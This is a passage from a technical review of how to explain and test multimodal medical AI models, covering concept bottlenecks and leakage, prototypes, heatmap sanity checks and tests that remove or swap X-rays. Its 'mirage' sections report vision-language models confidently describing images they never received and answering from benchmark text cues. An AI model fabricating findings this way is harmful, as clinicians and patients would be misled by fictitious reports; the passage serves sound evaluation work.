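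Deleting "fever" from a note is easy, but removing a white patch realistically from a chest X-ray takes a generative network, which may also change other things, as happened with the networks DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 X-rays. With multimodal inputs, the edited image may also conflict with the note. If the patch is gone but the note still describes crackles in the same part of the lung, the combination may be unlike any patient in the training data, and the model's response may be a poor guide to its behaviour with real patients.

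Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person and partly because they can't account for facts outside the database. Patients may also mistake them for medical advice. If a patient learns that a lower blood-test result would have changed her risk score, she has learned something about the model, but a drug that lowers the result wouldn't necessarily make her safer.

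### Written explanations

A paragraph of reasons can come from three quite different arrangements, and a doctor can't tell which one she is reading from the style.

In the simplest kind of explanation, the model that gives the answer also writes the rationale. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first. Even then, the model might have given the same answer without it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that such text may be a rationalisation, and recommends separately assessing its clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the input and faithfulness.

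Khan and colleagues had a small vision-language model fill in a form with its impression, the supporting evidence, an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, the limitations of its assessment and a safety note. Across 50 patients, the score averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.00, so it was practically the same for everyone and a doctor could learn nothing from it about an individual patient. When the researchers gave the model extra evidence, including the heatmap statistics, the scores began to vary, but a fifth of the forms no longer contained any limitations or safety note.

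A second model may instead write the rationale afterwards. It receives the patient's data, the first model's answer, and perhaps a heatmap or similar cases, but it has no access to the first model's computation. *ProtoMedAgent* (2026) describes a system that takes a bone-density scan of the lower spine and a patient record, and retrieves similar examples. When a general-purpose language model has to turn this evidence into a report, it can invent similarities that justify the prediction. *ProtoMedAgent* proposes first converting the evidence into a limited set of discrete statements, which limits what the language model can invent.

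In the third arrangement, each sentence of a report comes with a region of the image. A reader who sees "local consolidation in the left mid lung" beside a box on the film can look inside the box. MS-CXR, the chest X-ray collection on which Imran and colleagues tested their method, pairs phrases like this with marked regions, so developers can measure how often a system chooses the right region.

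Of the three, this is the easiest for a clinician to check in a few minutes, and it can reveal that a reported finding is not on the film. But the region may have had no influence on the sentence. The note-only model could write "consolidation" because the note mentions fever, and a separate component could then link the sentence to the whitest part of the lung. If that part really is consolidated, the report will be correct, but the explanation will be wrong about how the model produced it.

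### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first identifies named findings, then uses them to reach a diagnosis. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions in sequence. The first, g, turns an image x into scores for a list of concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, turns those scores into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). For the pneumonia system, the concepts might be consolidation and an enlarged heart from the film, and fever and cough from the note.

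A doctor can compare each finding with the film and correct it. If the model gives consolidation a score of 0.80 but she recognises a fold of skin, she can set the score to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers call this an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a doctor can also intervene in advance to give the model information, for example that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

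The first function is an ordinary deep network, and nothing in the design explains why consolidation scored 0.80. The doctor can follow the step from findings to diagnosis, but she has to judge the step from film to findings by looking at the film herself. The design therefore works best with findings she can see.

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) built a model with 11 findings and six labels, which were five conditions and "no relevant finding". A radiologist specified which conditions can cause which findings. The model calculates how likely each finding would be if the patient had a given set of conditions:

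P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) ∏ⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product covers the conditions that are present. The number ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from condition j to finding k, and λₖ allows for findings with some other cause. For example, the radiologist linked opacities, which are hazy or white areas on the film, to pneumonia, heart failure and suspected cancer. With invented strengths of 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.4 for heart failure, and an invented λₖ of 0.1, a patient with pneumonia alone would have opacities with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the patient also had heart failure, the probability would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73. The model then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the most probable conditions from the findings.

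When Rafferty and colleagues let another version learn all its links from the data, without the radiologist's restrictions, it linked pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to the finding "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46. A reader could at least see this mistake, which would have been much harder to find inside an ordinary network.

### Concept leakage

The diagnosis step is readable only to the extent that each concept score reflects the concept it is named after. A score can also carry other information, which is called concept leakage. Suppose that films with the sicker hospital's marker tend to get a consolidation score of 0.82, while films with the same white patch but no marker get 0.74. A doctor reads both as "consolidation present", but the second function can learn that scores above 0.80 go with more pneumonia, and so use the marker through the consolidation score.

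Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the diagnosis as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the model's representation of a finding, Ĉ, reveals more about the diagnosis, Y, than the true finding, C, does. A score can also leak information about a different finding. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a practical test that trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores, then compares how well they predict the final label. If the scores predict it better, they contain information about the final label that the true concept labels don't.

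The clearest evidence on the scale of the problem comes from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026). It examines the standard test collection for concept models, which has 11,788 images of 200 bird species, with labels for features such as beak shape and wing colour. Widely used concept models identify more than 70% of the birds, but the best classifier given only the human labels for each image identified just 37.5%. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, because a single online worker labelled each image and made mistakes, and because an image contains finer detail than a yes-or-no label.

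Limiting each concept score to evidence from a small patch of the photograph reduced the accuracy of identifying species from the scores from 72% to 43%. This suggests that the "wing" and "beak" scores had been carrying clues to the species from elsewhere in the picture. Some of the restricted models still used the bird's head to score its body, wings and tail. The audit also examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers but show the user a single score. Their predictions could not be reconstructed from the visible scores, and covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed them.

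*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a partial remedy, which is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. This would remove the difference between 0.82 and 0.74, but it would not help if the marker pushed a doubtful finding from no to yes. Saralajew and colleagues add that a pattern of yes-or-no values can still identify a species if every training image of that species has the same concept labels.

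Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are usually too hostile to leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has no concept for scales, for example, it will be bad at recognising reptiles when it can use only the concepts on its list, and some leakage can make up for the missing one. His experiments suggest that such a model can stay accurate and still respond properly to corrections, provided its training also rewards right answers when a user has corrected all the concepts. He calls this benign leakage. He accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general.

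This is a good defence of leaky models for a doctor who wants a better answer after correcting the findings. It is a weaker defence for a doctor who reads the findings to learn why the model predicted pneumonia, because they leave out part of the reason. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of findings can fully explain its predictions. But a strict bottleneck would at least perform visibly worse when its list was too short, which would show that something was missing.

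### Prototype models

A prototype model classifies a new image by comparing it with typical examples learned in training. In ProtoPNet, one of the best-known designs, the examples are parts of images. The network measures how closely regions of the new image resemble each prototype and determines the diagnosis from those similarities. For a chest X-ray, the explanation might be that an area of the left lung resembles an area from an earlier patient with pneumonia. Retrieval produces a similar display, but a prototype model uses the comparison to compute its answer.

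The network measures similarity by comparing lists of numbers, so a doctor who sees two matching pieces of lung doesn't know whether they match in texture, brightness or some trace of the scanner. The pictures may also be misleading about location. Saralajew and colleagues note that a network's deep features need not line up with the part of the image at the same position, so a prototype that appears to concern one corner of the lung may depend on a much larger area. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises clinicians to examine how the developers constructed and validated the prototypes.

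### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument, which is close to the one Babic and colleagues make about approximations, is that an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

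A simple model can closely match another model's predictions and still use different features, so agreement alone doesn't make it a correct explanation. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used only those two could produce much the same predictions.

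The central argument is sound for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against those that make a limited claim. A limited explanation can be incomplete without being false, as long as nobody presents it as a full account of the model. For example, "Replacing this X-ray with a clear one leaves the score at 0.70" is completely true of the note-only model. It leaves out almost everything about how the model works, but it gives the radiologist the fact she most needs.

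Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her strongest evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She is more cautious about images, where she accepts that deep learning has brought large gains but claims that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

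### Whether accuracy suffers

The opposite view, that interpretable models may predict less well than complex ones, is still common. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) express it in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, a review of 43 studies.

Rafferty and colleagues' chest X-ray model supports Rudin, as interpretability appears to have improved its accuracy. The model's average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.683 for a network of the same type that went straight from image to diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their model's probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies.

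The comparison favoured the concept model more than it appears to, because its training included labels for 11 findings that the direct network never received. The researchers took both the findings and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports by searching for phrases, and one of the "findings" is infection, which is closer to a diagnosis of pneumonia than to something visible on a film. They trained the concept network on findings alone, which prevents one kind of leakage, but they passed on its probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, which still allows another. The network was worst of all at recognising consolidation, the white patch a doctor might want to check, with an AUROC of 0.725.

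Other results point the same way but need similar care. Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *DCG-Net* that their concept-based model matches or beats the best existing accuracy on images of white blood cells and skin lesions. But in the bird audit, the models that came closest to using only their named concepts lost a great deal of accuracy. To show that a concept model is interpretable without losing accuracy, developers therefore need to show both that it is accurate and that its accuracy comes from the named concepts.

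There is less evidence on models that combine a scan with a patient's record. *ProtoMedAgent* uses prototypes for this combination, but it focuses mainly on keeping the written report tied to the evidence rather than on whether prototypes reduce accuracy. Khan and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on combinations of text and image features from 1,000 chest X-ray studies. Text alone gave an AUROC of 0.918, and adding statistics from the image and its heatmap raised this only to 0.925. The text was the radiologist's report on the X-ray, so the classifier had something close to the answer. The classifier wasn't really interpretable either, because its text features came from a large pretrained model and have no readable meaning.

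Rudin's claim is harder to defend for large pretrained models. The direct network in the chest X-ray study was InceptionV3, an older design pretrained on everyday photographs. Beating it is little evidence of how a bottleneck model would compare with a vision-language model trained on a vast collection of images and text. A vision-language model can also answer questions that nobody listed in advance, while a bottleneck of 11 findings can express only those findings.

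Developers have tried to get longer lists of concepts by having pretrained models suggest and label them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in the developers' own evaluations. The approach also fails in specialties whose findings are hard to put into words or not covered by the pretrained model's training.

A developer can instead train a bottleneck to imitate an existing black box. *AnyBottle* (2026) does this, and its own discussion of risks warns that a faithful bottleneck may copy the black box's shortcuts without exposing them. An automated agent also names the concepts, and in the experiments no person had to check the names. Although this looks like an interpretable model, it has much in common with the approximations that Rudin criticises. (Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's internal numbers into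 readable features, leave the large model in place and interpret it from the inside.)

Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for structured data such as laboratory values, and it is plausible for narrow imaging tasks where radiologists already agree on the relevant findings. It is unproven against the strongest pretrained models, particularly on combined inputs. She also proposed, more modestly, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That proposal doesn't depend on whether her broader claim is true, and a hospital can ask a vendor for the figure. If the interpretable model is about as good and passes a leakage test, there's little reason to buy the black box.

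### Matching the kind to the purpose

The table covers the five purposes, discussed earlier, for which a hospital or research group might want an explanation. It assumes that someone has tested the chosen explanation against the model.

| Purpose | Kinds to try first | Why they fit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one case | Concept bottleneck model; report that links sentences to regions | The clinician can compare each finding with the film in a few minutes | The answer came from leaked information or from the note |
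| Finding shortcuts before deployment | Grad-CAM for visible marks; similar cases for differences between scanners or hospitals | The auditor can look through many cases for a pattern | A sound model's map also highlights the mark, or a diffuse shortcut leaves no visible trace |
| Investigating an error | Counterfactuals that change one input at a time; corrections to concept scores | Each change tests a suspected cause | An edited image differs in more than one way |
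| Informing or answering a patient | Counterfactuals about facts in her record, with a clinician's explanation | She can recognise a wrong fact and contest it | She takes a statement about the model as advice about treatment |
| Suggesting a scientific hypothesis | Prototypes; generated counterfactual images | They can reveal a pattern that nobody had named | The pattern comes from the instrument or the generator |

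## Checking that the model uses every input it is given

Testers have to establish that an X-ray influenced a model's answer before they test whether a heatmap or written report correctly describes how. If the X-ray had no influence, an explanation that describes it is worthless, however well it fits the anatomy. The check is also easy, because testers don't need access to the model's internal numbers and only have to change an input and run the model again. Asking the model which inputs it used can't replace this check, because its reply would also need testing.

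### Removing and swapping inputs

The tester changes one modality at a time and leaves everything else as it was. For the pneumonia system, she would run:

1. The original X-ray and note, twice, because some models vary their answers to identical inputs.
2. The note without the X-ray, and without any warning that the X-ray is missing.
3. The note with another patient's X-ray, once from a patient with the same diagnosis and once from a patient with the opposite one.
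4. The X-ray without the note, and then with other patients' notes chosen in the same way.

She records every answer, the score behind it, any refusal, and the overall accuracy. The second and third runs would show that the note-only model uses only the note.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers change when an input is removed. Suppose that removing the X-rays lowers the number of right answers from 84 in 100 to 80. The X-rays may have corrected 4 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 12 and spoiled 8. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, therefore sort questions into four groups: right with and without the images, right only with them, right only without them, and wrong both times. They tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. Removing the images lowered the commercial models' accuracy by 5.7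 percentage points on the physicians' questions but by 39.8 on the public health nurses' questions. A measure of how much a model uses images therefore means little unless readers know which questions were used. The models built for medicine showed little sign of using the images, and many of their correct answers stayed correct without them.

A test that removes an input also needs a measure that the input could affect. *IMCBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations about images, removed the image and the patient's record separately. Its accuracy score graded how well a model described what the image looked like, so the record had little chance to affect it. Removing the record changed the score by only 0.01 on a scale from 1 to 5.

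### Answers about images that were not there

*MIRAGE* (March 2026), a Stanford paper by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, describes the best-known removal test. It uses "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that the model never received. The researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions, called Phantom-0, in 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. Each question asked about an image, but the researchers attached none and did not mention its absence. Another model then checked each reply for any sign of uncertainty or admission that the image was missing. The mirage rate, which is the percentage of replies with neither, averaged more than 60% across the frontier models they tested (the most capable models from the leading companies).

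Some of the replies were very specific. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report under the usual headings, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from a brain scan that did not exist. The invented findings tended towards serious disease. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate for nearly every model. In the companies' own chat interfaces, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought the mirages back.

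In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore result in a fictitious report. The surrounding software should confirm that the film has arrived, because the model may not detect that it is missing.

Asadi and colleagues next ran four frontier models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with and without the images. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image) × 100%

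The average was between 70% and 80%, but it varied widely between models. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, the paper's counts imply a mirage score of 71% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for Gemini 3 Pro.

They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and the radiologists. Since the model never saw an X-ray, it must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answer options were written, which the radiologists had no reason to study.

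In a further test, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that the model has two modes and picks up more hidden cues when it behaves as if the image were there, but nobody has confirmed this by looking inside the model. Even so, a tester who announces that the image is missing may underestimate how much the model can answer without it, so the second run in the list above gives no warning.

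### What a high mirage score means

A high mirage score mainly indicates a problem with the benchmark. If a model can get three quarters of its usual score without the images, that score is poor evidence that it can read them. To address this, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them.

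Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores after B-Clean can only be used to compare the models used in the cleaning. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete nearly half of a sound benchmark. It also deletes exactly the questions that a model guessed correctly from the text. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

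The mirage score itself also gives credit for luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that knew nothing would still be right half the time. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected by chance, c, from both figures:

corrected score = (accuracy without the image − c) ÷ (accuracy with the image − c)

Two visual benchmarks had nearly identical raw ratios of 0.83 and 0.85, but the correction changed these to 0.27 and 0.66. The tested model needed the images far more on one benchmark than on the other.

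None of this shows what a model does when it has an image. In the post *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, treats the Stanford results as evidence that models don't understand the visual world. He infers that work such as architecture and film editing is probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues claim less, and explicitly say they don't mean that models never use images. A model that can guess an answer from the question may still change it when the image contradicts the guess. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA rose from 32% without the images to 69% with them, so it was clearly getting some information from them.

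### Swapping films between patients

To find out whether a model uses the X-ray it is given, a tester has to change the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using eight openly available systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five systems took images and text, two took only text, and one took only images. For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with the same label for that finding, and then with one from a patient with the opposite label.

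A model that reads the finding correctly should keep its answer after the same-label swap and change it after the opposite-label swap. The same-label swap is needed because an unstable model may also change its answer after an opposite-label swap. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers after opposite-label swaps and 22% after same-label swaps. The difference of about 31 points is evidence that it responded to the finding itself, although a model that read every finding correctly would have shown a difference of 100 points. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15% of its correct answers after one kind of swap and 14% after the other, so its changes were almost unrelated to the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

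Accuracy would not have revealed this. One text-only system scored 55.3% on the full set, higher than two of the systems that received the X-rays. On a subset in which every patient had the finding in question, it scored 91.8% and beat all the multimodal systems that used the X-ray, because it nearly always answered yes. On the questions that required the X-ray, the best multimodal system beat the text-only system by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on patients with and without the finding. That advantage is real but small for a system that receives the X-ray.

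Ye and colleagues used simple graphs to build a stricter version of the swap. They drew each graph twice, moving one point so that the same question had a different right answer, and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the image and gives the same answer both times scores zero, even though one of its answers may be right.

### Why a blank image can mislead

Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the films, or replaced them with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The results depended heavily on which change they made. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers, which suggests that about a third depended on the film. With noise or the cat, it answered "no" every time and lost well over half of its correct answers. The opposite-label swap changed 48%.

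A model's response to a blank or meaningless image partly reflects how it handles unusual inputs. Qwen3-VL-32B kept its correct "no" answers when shown noise because "no" was its default, but it may well have used the film to reach those answers originally. Gemma-4-26B sensibly refused to answer any question about a finding when it had no image. A tester who counts these refusals as wrong answers will report a collapse in accuracy, and one who excludes them will have no answers to score.

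Swaps avoid this problem because the model still receives a real chest X-ray. But swapped films, like edited ones, can conflict with the note, as when a film showing a pacemaker is paired with a note about a healthy teenager. Matching the replacement patient on age, sex and type of film reduces this risk. A cautious tester runs both removals and swaps, and is suspicious of any conclusion that only one of them supports.

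### Where mirages come from

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. A model learns by being penalised when it gives the right answer a low probability. They prove that the best possible model that uses the image beats the best possible model that ignores it by an average of

I(answer; image | question)

The mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question, measures how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. If the answers can be predicted almost entirely from the questions, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly rewards the model for using the image. Training data also contain almost no examples in which the image is missing and the right response is to say so.

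One study tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, pairing each question in turn with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. When given one of the three invalid images, the models answered as if it supported the question between 45% and 88% of the time. In one family of models, the rate fell from 45% for the smallest to 28% for the largest. An automated judge produced these figures, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted such answers.

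Training the models further to refuse the invalid images reduced the rate to between 3% and 18%, but they then also refused some valid images. One model, trained four times with different random starting points, refused between 3.5% and 25% of the valid images. On average, it still answered for 24% of the wrong images that were of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray in radiology. A hospital could easily make that mix-up, and it is the hardest of the three for a model to detect.

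*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models while they had an image. Nobody can directly observe whether an answer used the image, so the researchers compared it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. They labelled the original answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if it responded that it had no image. They then reworded each question several times to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish mirages from genuine answers using the model's internal numbers.

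On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the basic probe was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier given only the text of the responses. Another probe, which used the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the image, was right at least 96% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came from comparing those same two runs, and anyone who can run the model twice can compare the answers without a probe.

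Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from clues in the text and another in which it builds a false image internally and answers from that. As part of their evidence, they measured how much the question's wording, without the image, raises the log-probability of the right answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". The increase averaged 1.20 on a general academic benchmark but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the wording made the right answer less likely and mirages were still common. If they are right, rewriting the questions would prevent only the first kind. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and have not tested it by altering the model's internal numbers.

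Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, object to labelling a model's answer a mirage because it stays the same when the image is removed. If a patient's note suggests pneumonia and the X-ray confirms it, a model that reads the X-ray perfectly will give the same answer with and without it. This objection seems right, and it applies to any removal test on a single patient. Agreement between the two runs is informative only over many patients, including some whose X-ray and note disagree.

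Hao and Floresca instead start with cases that the model answers correctly and confidently, then gradually add noise or blur until the image is black. They find the point at which the share of confident correct answers is no better than a fixed answer would achieve, and count how often the model still commits to an answer. MedGemma, a medical model, did so in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage. The other two models tested had too few confident correct answers to study. Hao and Floresca note that an answer at this point may still rest on something visible. The gradual approach is still useful because blurred films are much more common in hospitals than missing ones.

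### Dividing the credit between inputs

To express each modality's contribution as a single number, developers usually use the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A modality's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings across every order in which the modalities could be added.

Suppose a hospital measures the accuracy of an invented pneumonia system under four conditions:

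| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Image only | 0.62 |
| Note only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.84 |

There are two possible orders. If the image comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.62. If it comes second, it raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84. The same reasoning applies to the note:

image = ½[(0.62 − 0.50) + (0.84 − 0.80)] = 0.08

note = ½[(0.80 − 0.50) + (0.84 − 0.62)] = 0.26

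The two values add up to 0.34, the whole improvement from 0.50 to 0.84, and the image accounts for about 24% of it. The mirage score for the same system is 0.80 ÷ 0.84, or 95%. After correction for chance, it is 0.30 ÷ 0.34, or 88%. Three modalities would give six orders and eight conditions to test, and each further modality doubles the number of conditions.

The interaction, calculated as before but from accuracies, is 0.84 − 0.62 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.08. A negative value usually means that the inputs share some information (redundancy). The image alone raises accuracy by 0.12, but it adds only 0.04 when the model already has the note, because many patients with a white patch also have a fever and a cough.

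Redundancy could explain the −0.08, but so could a model that neglects the film whenever it has a note, even if the film holds plenty of new information. To tell these apart, the tester can swap the films of patients whose film and note disagree. If the answers rarely change, the model is neglecting the film.

A low image share is not necessarily an error. When a note already records the result of an earlier scan, a doctor would also learn little from the film. The 0.04 may matter more than its size suggests if it comes from patients whose notes are misleading. The 24% may be acceptable for a system that sorts patients using everything known about them, but it should worry a radiologist who wants a second reader of the film.

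Two models can also have the same shares even though they combine the inputs differently. For the patient with a score of 0.70, the image and the note each get a share of 0.30 in both the adding model and the joint model from the start of the report, but the interaction is zero in the adding model and 0.50 in the joint model. Anyone who reports Shapley values for two modalities should also report the interaction.

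All these figures depend on how the test defines "without the note" and "without the image". Suppose the invented system often refuses to diagnose from the image alone, and the tester counts refusals as errors, so the image-only accuracy is 0.40. The image's Shapley value then drops to −0.03 and the interaction becomes +0.14. The image now appears slightly harmful by itself and synergistic with the note, although the system's behaviour with both inputs has not changed.

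SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the same idea to a single prediction, dividing a score such as 0.70 among individual words, image patches or laboratory values. Twenty such features have more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample. It also has to replace each feature it leaves out with something, so the problem of the blank image recurs on a smaller scale.

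*MM-SHAP* (2022) introduced modality shares of this kind for models that combine images and text. It calculates a Shapley value for each word and image patch, then adds up the absolute values for each modality to get its percentage of the total. This percentage measures influence on the output, whereas the 24% above measures a contribution to accuracy. In its tests, the text share correlated with accuracy at only about 0.02 for most models and tasks. A pneumonia model that relied on the hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray could therefore have a high image share.

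## Checking heatmaps and other attributions against the model

A heatmap should show when a model relies on the hospital's marker, but only if it is faithful to what the model uses. A team can test this without asking a radiologist whether the map looks sensible. It makes sense to start with a test that can reject a whole method in an afternoon and to compare the map with radiologists' outlines last, because an outline contains no information about the model.

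### Randomising the weights

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers erases everything the network learned, so a heatmap that showed how it produced its output should become unrecognisable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and recomputed the heatmap each time.

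When the researchers randomised the model's upper layers, the Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the sharp, detailed maps from guided backpropagation barely did. These mostly traced the edges in the photograph, which an edge detector can do without training. On a chest film, such a method would pick out the ribs and the border of the heart, and a radiologist might well find the result convincing.

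A method passes if the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation falls close to zero. A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps rank the regions in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. For a multimodal model, the tester can randomise the image and text components separately. If a map over the film changes little after the image component is randomised, it doesn't describe what that component learned. MATEX's maps could stay partly the same because it strengthens the regions named in the radiology report.

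Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that always highlighted the least important regions would pass too.

### Deleting and restoring regions

The deletion test removes the regions the heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. Suppose the pneumonia system gives each of two patients a score of 0.70. The tester divides each film into 100 squares, blurs the 10 the heatmap ranks highest, leaves the note unchanged, and runs the system again. Both scores fall to 0.45.

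Blurring any tenth of a film might disturb the model, so she also needs a control. She restores the film, blurs 10 randomly chosen squares and records the fall in the score. She does this 20 times, with a new random set each time. These are the invented results:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after blurring the 10 marked squares | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average fall after blurring 10 random squares | 0.04 | 0.22 |
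| Random sets that lowered the score by 0.25 or more | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

For patient A, the marked squares mattered much more than the others. For patient B, the heatmap did little better than chance, although the first row is the same for both patients. Even patient A's result could be luck, because a meaningless set of squares would beat all 20 random sets about once in 21 attempts. A reasonable pass criterion is that the marked squares lower the score more than the random ones do over a few hundred patients, by a margin the team chose in advance.

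The random squares should match the marked ones in arrangement as well as number, since blurring one solid block may change the model's output more than blurring ten scattered squares. They should also lie inside the chest. Blurring the black border of the film changes almost nothing, so a control that included it would make any heatmap look good.

The insertion test runs the other way, starting with a fully blurred film and restoring the marked squares first. Testers often restore the film in many small steps and report the area under the resulting curve, which is the average score along the way. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this for DenseNet121, a network trained to classify chest X-rays, and for several vision-language models. DenseNet121's area was 0.690 when its heatmap set the order and 0.666 when the order was random, a small but statistically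 clear difference of 0.024. They conclude that DenseNet121 passed the test and the vision-language models failed, but the vision-language models' differences were at most 0.024 in either direction, so the test barely separated them from DenseNet121 by size of difference.

In their main experiment, they hid one patch at a time in a 16-by-16 grid and recorded how much each patch affected the model's preference for its answer, which took 256 runs per case. They then compared the resulting map with the model's attention map. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the rank correlation lay between −0.05 and −0.17, so patches with more attention tended, very slightly, to matter less. On a second dataset, it was about +0.06. On both datasets, the attention map gave almost no indication of which patches affected the answer.

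LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a higher correlation of +0.14, but 99.1% of its answers were the same when it was given only the text. The image hardly affected its answers, so there was little for its attention to match, which is why the removal and swap tests should come first. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report this correlation for DenseNet121 or their other classifier, so it isn't clear what a good heatmap would score on this test.

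Deletion can mislead because an X-ray with parts removed is as unlike the images the model was trained on as a blank one is. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent-2, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays, by covering the radiologist's box on images from one dataset. This had a larger effect than covering a random region, by 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with blur. Both covers showed that the box mattered here, but a tester who uses only one kind won't know whether the result depends on that choice.

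Duplicate evidence causes a different error. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, hiding either white patch may leave the score at 0.70 because the other is enough, so a deletion test that hides one patch at a time would show neither as important. Restoring either patch to a blurred film would raise the score, so both tests are worth running. The tester should also keep each patient's own note, since the patch affects the joint model's score much less without the fever and cough.

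### Repeating the explanation

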